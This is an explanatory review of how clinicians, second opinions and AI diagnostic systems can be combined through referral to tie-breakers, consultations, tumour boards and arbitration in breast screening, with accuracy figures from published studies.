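The tie-breaker is probably less accurate on disputed cases than on others, though we have so far assumed she is equally accurate on both. Whatever misled one reader, such as a faint shadow or unusual anatomy, may mislead her too. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* gives an idea of how much difficulty affects accuracy. Experts who diagnosed images of skin lesions were right 74.1% of the time when confident and 55.6% when not. Groups of eight non-experts were right 68.5% of the time overall, about the same as a single expert, but only 59.3% on answers given with low confidence.

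The tie-breaker's accuracy therefore matters only on the disputed cases. In the example, the AI system is right and the clinician wrong in 13.5% of all cases, and the reverse is true in 8.5%, so the system is right in about 61% of disputes. Referring disputes to the tie-breaker is more accurate than always following the system if and only if the tie-breaker settles more than 61% of them correctly.

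| Tie-breaker's accuracy on disputed cases | Accuracy of all final decisions |
|---|---|
| 85% | 95.2% |
| 75% | 93.0% |
| 61% | 90.0%, the same as the AI system alone |
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 39% | 85.0%, the same as the clinician alone |

The comparison works for any pattern of shared errors, since it needs only the share of disputes in which the AI system is right. But the pattern affects that share and the number of disputes. Suppose the clinician and the system are still 85% and 90% accurate, but are both wrong in 5% of cases instead of 1.5%. They now disagree in only 15% of cases, so the tie-breaker has less work, but even a perfect tie-breaker could reach only 95% accuracy. The system is also right in two-thirds of the disputes, so the tie-breaker has to be right more often than before to improve on it.

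*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated how accurate tie-breakers are on disputed cases, using more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on lesions seen during colonoscopy. The others ranged from deepfake videos to fake hotel reviews. The researchers paired people who had judged the same case without AI help, and used one person's answer to settle the other's disagreement with the AI system. The tie-breakers therefore did not know there was a dispute.

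Disputes in which the AI system was right made up 21% of all cases, and disputes in which it was wrong made up 13%. Tie-breakers agreed with the system 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. These figures imply that tie-breakers settled about 62% of disputes correctly. The AI system was also right in about 62% of disputes, so on average, sending disputes to a tie-breaker was about as accurate as following the system every time. These are rounded averages over very different tasks, and a particular department could do better or worse.

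Referral was more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which a clinician sees the AI system's advice and makes the final decision. People who disagreed with the system adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, so they settled about 52% of disputes correctly. Over all cases, referral was more accurate by 4.5 percentage points. The gain was 2.2 points for experienced endoscopists, 1.1 for less experienced ones, and 3.3 and 4.7 in the two skin cancer sets. The last figure is uncertain because it comes from 20 dermatologists and 24 images.

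Referral can be less accurate than advice when the tie-breaker is little better than chance. In the hotel review task, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI system 87%. People who saw the system's answer and its stated accuracy did about 6 points better than referral did. Trusting the system more worked better because the human tie-breaker had little to add.

### A tie-breaker who sides with her colleague

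Two clinicians with the same habits may make the same mistakes, and a tie-breaker who knows what her colleague thinks may be reluctant to contradict him. Berger and colleagues model this in *The hybrid confirmation tree* by supposing that one person copies the other's answer in a certain share of cases and judges independently in the rest. The model doesn't require literal copying, since shared habits produce the same pattern.

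In the example, the first clinician is right in only 39% of disputes. If the tie-breaker copies him a quarter of the time, her accuracy on disputed cases falls from 85% to 73%, and overall accuracy falls from 95.2% to 92.7%. If she copies him half the time, the figures fall to 62% and 90.1%, and nearly all the advantage over the AI system is lost. If she always copies him, the hospital pays for a second physician and gets the first one's accuracy of 85%. In every case, the tie-breaker's own judgment is still correct for 85% of patients, so the copying would not show up in her general record.

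Leaning towards the AI system lowers accuracy less here than leaning towards the clinician, because the AI system is right more often. A tie-breaker who copied it in half the disputes would still bring overall accuracy to 92.6%, and one who always copied it would match its 90%. If the AI system were less accurate than the clinician, leaning towards the clinician would lower accuracy less.

An AI system is also more useful as a second reader when clinicians tend to make the same mistakes. If three clinicians are each right 85% of the time, and the second and third each copy the first in half of cases, their majority vote is right 87.2% of the time. Replacing the second clinician with an AI system that is right only 80% of the time but errs independently raises this to 88.8%, because the AI's mistakes overlap less with the clinicians'.

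Berger and colleagues tested referral on six sets of decisions, two of them about melanoma, a skin cancer. In one, 157 dermatologists each judged the same 100 close-up images of skin lesions, 20 of which were melanomas. The researchers trained an image classifier on more than 58,000 other images, then combined its answers with those of every possible pair of dermatologists. Referral was 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three dermatologists, and 8.5 points more accurate in a similar test with ordinary photographs. Across the six sets, referral used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than the vote and also outperformed groups of 15 people.

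In all six sets, however, the AI system alone was more accurate than referral, even where it was only slightly more accurate than a single person. If errors had been independent, two people and a slightly more accurate system should together have been more accurate than the system alone. But the recorded answers were not independent, as people agreed with one another, and with the AI system, more often than their accuracies alone would explain. In five of the six sets, they also agreed more with one another than with the system. The researchers had chosen the system's threshold to suit referral, so the comparison did not favour the system.

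### Rare diseases need two calculations

A single accuracy figure does not show which errors a tie-breaker prevents. In a hypothetical programme that screens 20,000 women, 100 have breast cancer. The radiologist and the tie-breaker each have 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity, while the AI system has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The errors of all three are independent.

The referral formula applies separately to women with and without cancer. It gives a combined sensitivity of 91.2% from the three sensitivities and a combined specificity of 99.1% from the three specificities.

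| Arrangement | Cancers found | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80 | 796 | 95.9% |
| AI system alone | 85 | 1,990 | 90.0% |
| Referral to an independent tie-breaker | 91 | 185 | 99.0% |
| Referral to a tie-breaker who always answers "no cancer" | 68 | 80 | 99.4% |
| Telling every woman she is healthy | 0 | 0 | 99.5% |

A tie-breaker who always answers "no cancer" makes the programme more accurate overall than one who reads the images, although the programme then finds 23 fewer cancers. The radiologist and the AI system disagree about 2,656 women, and only 29 of them have cancer, so always answering "no cancer" is right for about 99% of these women.

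Siding with the radiologist every time would be right in about 72% of disputes, because most disputes are the AI system's false alarms. But the system is right in 17 of the 29 disputes about women with cancer, and the programme would miss all 17 of those cancers. A screening programme should therefore measure its tie-breakers' accuracy separately for women with and without cancer. Accuracy for women with cancer is more important, but it takes longer to measure because few disputes involve them.

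In its simple form, the weighted voting theorem assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that both kinds of error matter equally. Neither assumption holds in screening. A programme may reasonably accept many needless recalls to find one more cancer, but a rule that minimises the total number of errors treats a needless recall as being as bad as a missed cancer.

In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) measured false positives and false negatives separately for groups of radiologists. They used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists, and drew random groups of up to 15. Under one rule, the group recalled a woman if a majority wanted to. Under another, it recalled her if the share of readers in favour reached a set quorum, above or below half. A further version weighted each reader's vote based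 on the logarithm of their odds of being right.

A single radiologist had an average sensitivity of 76.2% and wrongly recalled 33.6% of the healthy women. With one quorum, groups of five raised sensitivity to 86.1% without wrongly recalling more women. With another, they cut wrongful recalls to 22.6% without missing more cancers. Under all three rules, groups on average found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than their best member. Adding readers beyond about nine brought little further gain.

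These radiologists were reading a test set, and their false-alarm rate was several times the total recall rate of human readers at the two London services. The gains may therefore be smaller in routine screening, where there are fewer false alarms to remove.

A programme that uses an AI system can adjust the balance between sensitivity and false alarms by changing the system's threshold. Berger and colleagues point out that if the system in their referral procedure flags everyone, a woman is recalled when either human flags her, because a clear reading from the first sends her to the second. If the system flags nobody, she is recalled only when both humans flag her. Thresholds in between give intermediate balances. In each of their six sets, at least one threshold produced both higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than a majority vote of three people.

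### When there are many possible diagnoses

Most patients' symptoms have more than two possible explanations. A doctor who sees someone with a fever and joint pain may have dozens of diagnoses to consider. When the clinician and the AI system are both wrong, they will often give different answers, and their disagreement gives a tie-breaker a chance to catch the errors. But the tie-breaker may also propose a diagnosis that neither of them considered, which would leave a vote of three without a majority.

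Researchers have tried to solve this by pooling ranked lists of diagnoses. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* combined lists from physicians on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where clinicians solve written cases. Groups of two outperformed individuals, accuracy rose with groups of up to nine, and pooled non-specialists outperformed single specialists. Human experts had to judge whether each proposed diagnosis matched the correct one. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* automates this step, which it criticises as slow and open to disagreement. Pooling has also helped in narrower settings. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) simulated groups of general practitioners. *Combining independent decisions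 increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) combined the ratings of 13 readers on 300 X-rays of the lower back and of 14 readers on 100 MRI scans.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, added language models to the groups. They used 2,133 written cases from the same platform, for which physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of diagnoses, and had five models each list the five most likely diagnoses for every case. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since surpassed. A program converted all the answers to standard medical terms, so that two names for one disease counted as the same diagnosis.

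Each diagnosis then earned one point for a first-place ranking, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate the physicians or the model had been on other cases. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 ranks pneumonia first and an embolism second, while a model with a weight of 2 ranks the embolism first and pneumonia third. The embolism gets 2.5 points and pneumonia about 1.7, so the embolism comes first in the pooled list. The physician's ranking still counts, and a second physician who strongly favoured pneumonia could reverse the order.

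One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, although four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different errors. The models did not list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, individual physicians listed it 30% to 38% of the time, most often ranking it first, and groups of five physicians listed it 55% to 65% of the time. Conversely, when an individual physician missed the correct diagnosis, a model listed it in 31% to 51% of cases.

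The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. A second language model may therefore be a less independent tie-breaker than a physician. A physician and a model gave the same first diagnosis less often when both were wrong than they did overall. Their agreement is thus stronger evidence that they are right when a patient has many possible diagnoses than when the question is yes-or-no.

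The benefit in a clinic today is harder to estimate. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound for ordinary practice. Adding physicians also helped the best model least. Newer models probably miss fewer diagnoses that a physician could supply, but physicians can still contribute what they learn by examining the patient, which cannot be tested with written cases.

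## How do second opinions and consultations work among human clinicians?

In the referral formula, the tie-breaker makes the final decision and is assumed to judge the case independently. Ordinary second opinions rarely meet both conditions. Most are advice that the physician in charge can accept or reject, and the person giving it often knows the first clinician's opinion. Patients, physicians and institutions can all request a second opinion, and who makes the final decision depends largely on who requested it.

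| Who asks | Usual trigger | What the second clinician sees | Who decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Doubt about a serious diagnosis or a proposed operation | The patient, and whatever records, scans or slides come along | The patient, by choosing whose advice to follow |
| Physician, formally | A problem that needs more expertise | The patient and the full record | The physician in charge, with the patient's consent |
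| Physician, informally | A quick question | Often only what the colleague says | The physician in charge |
| Hospital or laboratory | A situation listed in its rules, such as a new cancer diagnosis | The patient, or the same slides | Usually the physician in charge or the reporting pathologist |
| Screening programme | Every image | The same image | The two readers together, a third reader or a panel |

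A patient who receives conflicting advice can settle the matter by choosing a doctor. Under the American Medical Association's current guidance, physicians should assure patients that they may seek a second opinion. The guidance also forbids physicians from ending the relationship solely because a patient consulted someone the physician had not recommended. The Washington State Medical Association adds that the second physician is generally free to take over the patient's care, though some choose not to.

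Physicians who ask a colleague for help can hand over some, all or none of the patient's care. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Consultations, Referrals, and Transfers of Care* (2019) defines a consultation as a request for an advisory opinion and a referral as a request to manage one or more of the patient's conditions. For example, a cardiologist consulted about a patient's heart failure writes recommendations, while one who accepts a referral treats the condition. In a transfer of care, the first physician hands over all of the patient's care.

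Hospitals sometimes require physicians to request a consultation. Staff rules at University Hospitals, an American hospital group, call for one when a critically ill patient does not respond to treatment or when significant questions arise about the right therapy. The physician in charge must write down why she wants the consultation and how involved the consultant should be. The consultant must examine the patient and sign a report.

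### When the consultant disagrees

According to LSU Law Center's *Obtaining a Consultation*, the physician in charge has the final say over treatment because asking for advice does not transfer responsibility for the patient. She may also know the patient's history better than the consultant does, or discover that the consultant is less skilled than she had thought. The LSU Law Center adds that a physician who writes an order has vouched for it, and it is no defence that a consultant suggested it. Kempt and Nagel's second physician would share the moral responsibility for a wrong diagnosis, but that would give the physician in charge little legal protection.

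Consultants may also contradict one another. KevinMD (2011), a website for physicians, describes this as a frequent problem with patients who have several illnesses. It gives the example of a patient with a recently placed heart stent who arrives with massive bleeding from a stomach ulcer. The drugs that stop a new stent from clotting also worsen bleeding, so a cardiologist will worry about stopping them and a gastroenterologist about continuing them. Both may be right about the organ they know best, but someone still has to decide, and neither specialty covers the whole decision.

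The LSU Law Center recommends that the physician in charge and the consultant explain their disagreement to the patient, preferably together. They should separate facts, such as laboratory results, from their interpretations. They may be able to negotiate a plan that everyone accepts. If the physician in charge decides not to follow the consultant's advice, she needs the patient's informed consent. If the patient prefers the consultant's plan, they should discuss whether the patient needs a different physician in charge.

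She should also consider another consultation, but the guidance warns against treating it as "a poll of the best two out of three", because she remains responsible however many colleagues she asks. This means a vote cannot bind her, but it may still be good evidence. If two radiologists have independently found a clot on a scan and she has not, she should have a very good reason to keep believing there is none. The warning makes more sense for the patient with the stent, since counting specialists' opinions would not help her weigh the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed.

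American physicians once had a formal tie-breaker. Under the American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics*, adopted in 1847, the majority prevailed when several physicians consulted, and the physician in charge broke any tie. If two physicians could not agree, they were to call a third "to act as umpire". If they could not find one, the patient chose whichever of the two they trusted more. A physician in the minority had to withdraw politely from the case.

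The procedure always produced a decision, but it removed the dissenter from the most uncertain cases. If the treatment failed, the physician most likely to suggest an alternative had already left. The code also required physicians to keep their discussions secret and not to hint that they had opposed any part of the treatment, so the patient might never learn of another view. Under the American Medical Association's current guidance on consultations, physicians should explain their recommendations clearly to the patient. The guidance provides no umpire or other procedure for resolving disagreements that remain after discussion.

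The compensation scheme for injured US federal employees still uses a tie-breaker to decide benefits. If an employee's own physician says that an injury prevents work and a physician chosen by the government disagrees, the law requires a third physician, known as a referee, to examine the employee. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OWCP Designed Procedures to Provide Reasonable Assurance Second Opinion and Referee Physicians* (2018) reports about 12,000 second opinions and 1,500 referee examinations a year.

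The scheme uses a referee only if the conflict affects benefits and both opinions are well reasoned and of roughly equal weight. A claims examiner therefore has to assess both opinions first, which filters out any with an obvious mistake. Software picks the next specialist in alphabetical order from a local list, so that neither side can choose a sympathetic one, and the scheduler skips anyone with a previous connection to the claim. The referee receives the entire case file, a statement of accepted facts and a list of questions. The claims examiner makes the final decision but gives the referee's report special weight if it is well reasoned.

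A hospital could copy the rotation and the filter for its own disputes. Giving the referee the whole file is more of a trade-off, because the referee can see everything relevant, including the other two physicians' reasoning, but may lean towards one of them before examining the employee. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found the selection procedures sound, but it reviewed the referees' qualifications and impartiality, not how often they were right.

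### Tumour boards

Cancer treatment often involves many specialties, so hospitals bring them together in a regular meeting called a tumour board. *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients* describes one at the Medical University of South Carolina that reviews patients diagnosed elsewhere. Surgeons, specialists in cancer drugs and radiotherapy, radiologists, pathologists, a genetic counsellor and nurses meet every week. Specialist radiologists and pathologists re-read each patient's images and slides, and the physician who received the referral, usually the surgeon, presents the case.

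Re-reading the scans and slides matters as much as the meeting. Most people in the room depend on the presenter's account of the patient, and a presenter who favours surgery may make the patient sound suited to it. The radiologist and pathologist have examined the scans and slides themselves and can correct at least part of that account. If the plan then changes, it may be because the re-reading found something new on a slide, in which case the patient would have benefited without any discussion.

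*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* examined second opinions in 120 cancer cases and counted only changes of diagnosis that altered treatment and were likely to affect the patient's health. There were 13 such changes (11%). The rate ranged from one in 30 patients with colorectal cancer to five in 30 with head and neck cancer.

Second opinions change the treatment advice more often than the diagnosis. In a lung cancer study cited by the review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, the first and second opinions differed on the diagnosis for 9% of patients, on how far the cancer had spread for 13%, and on treatment for 37%. In another study, of cancer surgery, the advice was identical in 68% of the cases that could be compared and had major differences in 16%. Many of these physicians agreed about the disease but disagreed about what to do, much as Dr. Parker and the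 AI system do about the small clot.

A board's agreed recommendation can hide this kind of disagreement. If the minutes contain only the plan, the treating physician cannot tell whether the board was unanimous or split five to four. If a sentence in the minutes also recorded the minority's view and its reasons, the physician could return to the alternative if the first treatment failed. The physician could also present it to the patient, though the 1847 code would have kept the minority's view from the patient.

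### What a curbside consultation leaves out

Physicians give each other much of their advice informally, without a meeting or a written report. In a "curbside" consultation, a physician asks a colleague, often in a corridor or by phone, about a patient the colleague does not examine. *Curbside Consultation Practices and Attitudes Among Primary Care Physicians and Medical Subspecialists*, a survey published in 1998, found that 70% of primary care physicians and 88% of specialists had taken part in at least one during the previous week. Gwiazdon and Stead (2026), in *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, still describe curbsides as ubiquitous, but say that there is no consensus on how to conduct them and that physicians typically learn by watching others.

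An inaccurate or incomplete account of the patient can lead to poor advice from the colleague. *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013) tested those accounts at Denver Health, a public hospital in Colorado. A hospitalist, a physician who specialises in hospital inpatients, answered each curbside (informal) request as usual, and could question the caller but not open the patient's record. A second hospitalist, who knew only the patient's identity and the question, then examined the patient and read the record on the same day. Afterwards the two compared what they had learned and advised.

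For 24 (51%) of the 47 patients who had both consultations, the caller had given an inaccurate or incomplete account. The caller got something wrong in 13 cases and left something out in 16, including five cases with both problems.

| | Accurate and complete account (23 patients) | Inaccurate or incomplete account (24 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal advice differed from curbside advice | 7 (30%) | 19 (79%) |
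| Formal consultation changed the patient's management | 6 (26%), all minor changes | 22 (92%), 10 of them major |

The left-hand column shows roughly how often two hospitalists differ even when the first has the right facts. The much higher figures on the right suggest that most of the remaining differences came from poor information, although complicated patients may be harder to describe and harder to agree about. In one case, the caller asked when to repeat a chest X-ray for a patient with low oxygen. The formal consultation led to a change of antibiotics, because the patient had sepsis from a bacterium resistant to several drugs. The caller had asked the wrong question, so a colleague who answered only that question could not have helped much.

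Neither the caller's seniority nor the number of questions the hospitalist asked predicted which accounts would be faulty. The hospitalists considered 18 of the 47 curbside consultations insufficient, but eight of the 24 faulty accounts had seemed sufficient to them.

The study was small and took place in one hospital, where residents and interns made most of the requests. The two hospitalists also judged their own advice, though an independent physician agreed with them in 24 of the 28 cases where they thought management had changed. A colleague who can open the patient's record would presumably catch some of the errors. But a physician who phones a colleague about a disagreement with an AI system may still repeat the omission that caused the disagreement.

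Formal consultations can also fail. *Generalist-to-specialist diagnostic consultations in a tertiary hospital* examined why 123 consultations fell short of its criteria. In 41, the symptoms had not yet developed into a recognisable pattern. Problems with carrying out or interpreting tests accounted for 39, and inadequate information from the patient for 12. When symptoms are still unclear, seeing the patient again in a week may help more than immediately asking another specialist.

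### What a changed diagnosis proves

Second opinions often change the diagnosis, but not every change corrects a mistake. In *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, Van Such and colleagues (2017) compared 286 patients' referral diagnoses with their final diagnoses at a single academic centre. The two were the same for 12% of patients. The final diagnosis was a more precise version of the first for 66%, and distinctly different for 21%.

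These figures are weaker evidence of diagnostic error than the press release from the centre, the Mayo Clinic, suggests. Primary care clinicians had referred these patients because their cases were puzzling or serious, and James Naessens, who led the research, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed* that diagnoses at ordinary visits would not be wrong 20% of the time. A referring clinician may also record a provisional diagnosis that she expects the specialist to replace. The specialist also sees the patient later, with more test results and sometimes new symptoms.

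Even when two clinicians have identical evidence, a second opinion that changes a diagnosis doesn't necessarily improve it. Suppose both are right about a yes-or-no question 85% of the time and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 25.5% of patients. If the hospital always adopts the second answer, half of the changes will replace a right answer with a wrong one, and accuracy will remain 85%.

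Some studies avoid this problem only by defining one opinion as correct. *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis* found major disagreements in 43% of cases of mouth and jaw disease, and took the specialist's reading as definitive. The specialist was probably right more often, but the study could not show this because it assumed it from the start.

How often second opinions lead to a change also depends on who the patients are and what counts as a change. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, 23 of 173 patients (13%) received a new diagnosis, but 21 of those 23 had arrived without one. Of the 26 patients who already had a diagnosis, only two received a different one. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, two specialists working together agreed with the first surgeon's diagnosis for only 53% of 485 patients. The review *Second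 opinions for spinal surgery* compares this result with another study in which agreement was 96%.

The same review reports that the second opinion in the larger disagreement supported surgery for only 143 of 425 patients. This may have spared many people an operation, but researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes to find out whether they benefited. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the first surgeon recommended surgery too readily or the second team was too cautious.

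A later test can sometimes show who was right. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites a study in which specialists re-read breast images from other hospitals. They disagreed with the original reading in 16% of cases, changed the patient's management in 7% and detected additional cancers in 4%. The additional cancers are much better evidence of benefit than the disagreement rate. But they don't show how often the second reader was wrong, since a patient the second reader wrongly reassures may not have the biopsy that would reveal the mistake.

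### A third pathologist for disputed biopsies

Researchers need a standard separate from both opinions to measure whether second opinions improve accuracy. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) used the consensus of three experienced breast pathologists, who had first read each biopsy independently. They argue that following the patients would not have shown which diagnosis was correct, because removing the tissue, treating the patient and watching her more closely all alter the course of the disease.

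They had 115 other pathologists each read 60 biopsies from a set of 240, without seeing anyone else's diagnosis. The pathologists chose among four categories of increasing severity: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. The researchers then combined the recorded readings by computer. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, a third reading decided, and if all three differed, the researchers used the middle of the three diagnoses.

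| Who gets a second opinion | Share of biopsies misclassified |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 24.7% |
| Only biopsies first read as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Biopsies for which the pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required one | 19.2% |
| Every biopsy | 18.1% |
| Every biopsy, with experienced pathologists giving all the opinions | 14.3% |

"Experienced" pathologists here are those who read at least ten breast biopsies a week. They misclassified 21.5% of biopsies when working alone, compared with 26.4% for the others, so the result in the last row reflects both their lower error rate when working alone and the benefit of a second opinion. The largest improvement came when a less experienced pathologist read first and experienced ones gave the second and third opinions. Berger and colleagues recommend this arrangement when senior clinicians are scarce.

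About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have rules on second opinions, and most of those rules cover new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Getting second opinions on these diagnoses was the only strategy in the simulation without a statistically significant benefit. Pathologists working alone misclassified only 3.9% of the invasive cancers, so there was little to correct. Laboratories may still want second opinions on these cases because treatment for invasive cancer is demanding. The pathologists wanted a second opinion in 35% of their readings, and for 71% of those, their laboratory's policy would not have required one.

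Second opinions helped most with biopsies that the first pathologist had found difficult or borderline, but they also reduced errors in the others. A hospital that seeks second opinions only when the physician feels unsure will therefore miss some errors that physicians make confidently.

Atypia was by far the hardest category. Single pathologists misclassified 52.2% of these biopsies, and no strategy brought the figure below 34%. The first two pathologists disagreed in 55.9% of cases, and in 12% all three differed. Some of the improvement probably came from the rule of taking the middle diagnosis in three-way splits, since atypia lies between benign tissue and carcinoma in situ and is often the middle answer. A laboratory with a different rule might gain less.

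The extra accuracy requires many more readings. Two pathologists agreed on the same biopsy 70.4% of the time, so giving every biopsy a second opinion would take about 230 readings per 100 biopsies and prevent between six and seven misclassifications. That is roughly 20 extra readings for each misclassification prevented. An ordinary laboratory would probably need even more, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult biopsies.

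The simulated pathologists also worked more independently than real ones do. About half of the pathologists reported that they usually hide their own diagnosis when asking for a second opinion, so many second readers know the first diagnosis. The panel's consensus could be wrong as well. If experienced pathologists tend to classify certain cells too severely, the panel will too, and the experienced readers will look more accurate than they are.

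### Two radiologists for every mammogram

Breast screening offers a firmer test of second opinions, because a missed cancer is often found later. Many European programmes have long used double reading, in which two radiologists assess every mammogram. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would send many healthy women for tests, so programmes add a consensus discussion between the readers or arbitration by a third reader or a panel. Double reading has been associated with more recalls than single reading when programmes omit this step and fewer when they include it.

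In Norway, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If both give a score of 1, the woman receives a clear result. If either gives 2 or more, the two discuss the case and decide whether to recall her, and they consult a third radiologist if they cannot agree. The discussion lets them exchange reasons, as Kempt and Nagel want from a second opinion, but most cases need no independent tie-breaker.

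Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed results from 487,118 women screened under this system between 2006 and 2017. Screening detected 3,024 cancers, and one of the two radiologists had scored 697 of them (23%) as normal. A single reader would have missed many of these. These 697 cancers tended to be smaller than those both radiologists had flagged (median diameter 11 mm versus 14 mm), and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes.

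The radiologists disagreed about 35,818 women, or 7.4% of the total. They recalled 8,810 of these women and dismissed the other 27,008. Within about two years, 340 (1.3%) of the dismissed women were diagnosed with breast cancer, compared with about 0.5% of the women whom both radiologists had scored as normal.

A tie-breaker's performance should be measured separately for patients with and without the disease, and these numbers make that possible. The consensus discussion recalled about 67% of the women with disputed cases who had or soon developed cancer, counting the 697 cancers found after recall and the 340 diagnosed later. It dismissed about 77% of the others. The 67% figure somewhat understates the discussion's performance, because some of the 340 tumours were not yet visible or appeared somewhere other than the original finding. It may also overstate performance in one respect, since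 the researchers could not follow every woman to her next screening.

Recalling all the disputed women would have meant about 79 additional recalls for each of those 340 later cancers, and would not have found them all. As a compromise, Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening the dismissed women again after one year instead of two. This would find some cancers sooner, but it would also mean more work for radiologists and probably more false alarms.

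Some women developed cancer between screenings after a radiologist's suspicion was dismissed. These cancers had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had spread to the lymph nodes. Interval cancers in women whom both radiologists had cleared were similar in size and spread, so the earlier suspicion had brought little advantage.

Of the 911 interval cancers in the study, 735 (81%) occurred in women whom both radiologists had scored as normal, so their cases were never discussed. Many of those tumours were probably invisible or absent at the time, since earlier reviews found that someone who knew where to look could see only 20–25% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. When the tumour was visible, both radiologists had missed it, and a better consensus meeting would not have helped.

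## What happened when human experts judged between clinicians and AI?

When two radiologists disagree about a mammogram in Norway's screening programme, they try to persuade each other. If a programme replaces one of them with an AI system, the arbitrators have to choose between a colleague's opinion and boxes drawn on an image. Researchers at first worked from old records in which nobody had seen an AI result, so they could only guess how arbitrators would choose.

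Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, used 275,900 mammograms from Britain and Hungary to simulate double reading with an AI system as the second reader. When the AI disagreed with the original first reader, they applied the original arbitration decision if there was one. Otherwise they used the original second reader's opinion, which always matched the first reader's, so the AI was automatically overruled. The simulated programme therefore could never find a cancer that both radiologists had missed. It needed 30% to 45% less human work, even though arbitrations rose from 3.3% of cases to 12.3%.

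### Twenty-two readers and 8,732 cases

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Lucy Warren and colleagues used real decisions instead of that assumption. They started with 25,000 women from each of two London screening centres and excluded those whose images Google's mammography system could not process, such as women with implants. After a few other exclusions, 45,602 remained.

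Each woman's case went through two versions of double reading. One used the recorded opinions of the two original human readers, and the other replaced the second reader's opinion with the AI system's output. Twenty-two readers from the two centres, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed a decision.

Each pair looked at the woman's mammogram, and her previous one if she had one, before seeing the two opinions. In the AI version, these were the first reader's notes and the system's boxes around suspicious areas, without scores or reasons. The readers had watched a ten-minute training video and practised on 100 cases with known answers, but only one of them had used AI before. Their decisions did not affect the women, who had been screened years earlier.

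| After arbitration | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Warren and colleagues tested whether the AI version was worse by more than five percentage points and found that it was not. Five points is a loose limit for specificity, because a programme could stay within it and still recall twice as many healthy women. The result was much better than the limit required.

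Sensitivity was below 50% because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. Screening had found 352 of these. Another 136 were interval cancers, which women noticed through symptoms before their next screening, and 235 were found at the next round three years later. A programme that found all 352 and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 48.7%. Of the 352, the human version found 92.6% and the AI version 92.3%.

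The human version did not reach 100% because the new arbitrators dismissed 26 cancers that the original arbitrators had recalled, even though both groups had the same two opinions to judge. Some decisions in the AI version would therefore probably have been different with another pair of arbitrators, whatever they thought of AI.

### What arbitration removed

The next table shows how many women at least one of the two readers flagged before arbitration, and how many the programme would have recalled afterwards. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

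| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Healthy women (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

In the AI version, arbitration cut the share of interval cancers flagged from 32.4% to 8.8% and the share of next-round cancers flagged from 34.0% to 8.1%. The AI version had flagged 73 more of these later cancers than the human version before arbitration but only 10 more after it, so most of the chance to find many cancers up to three years earlier was lost.

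In the AI version, arbitration also prevented the recall of about 3,860 healthy women, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. Without it, the programme would have recalled nearly 12% of healthy women. The AI version had more false alarms than the human version before arbitration, but fewer afterwards.

The arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI system's recalls of healthy women, but they also overruled 93 of its recalls of women who had cancer or soon developed it.

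| Women the AI system flagged | Number | Overruled by arbitrators |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Interval or next-round cancer | 105 | 80 (76%) |
| Healthy | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

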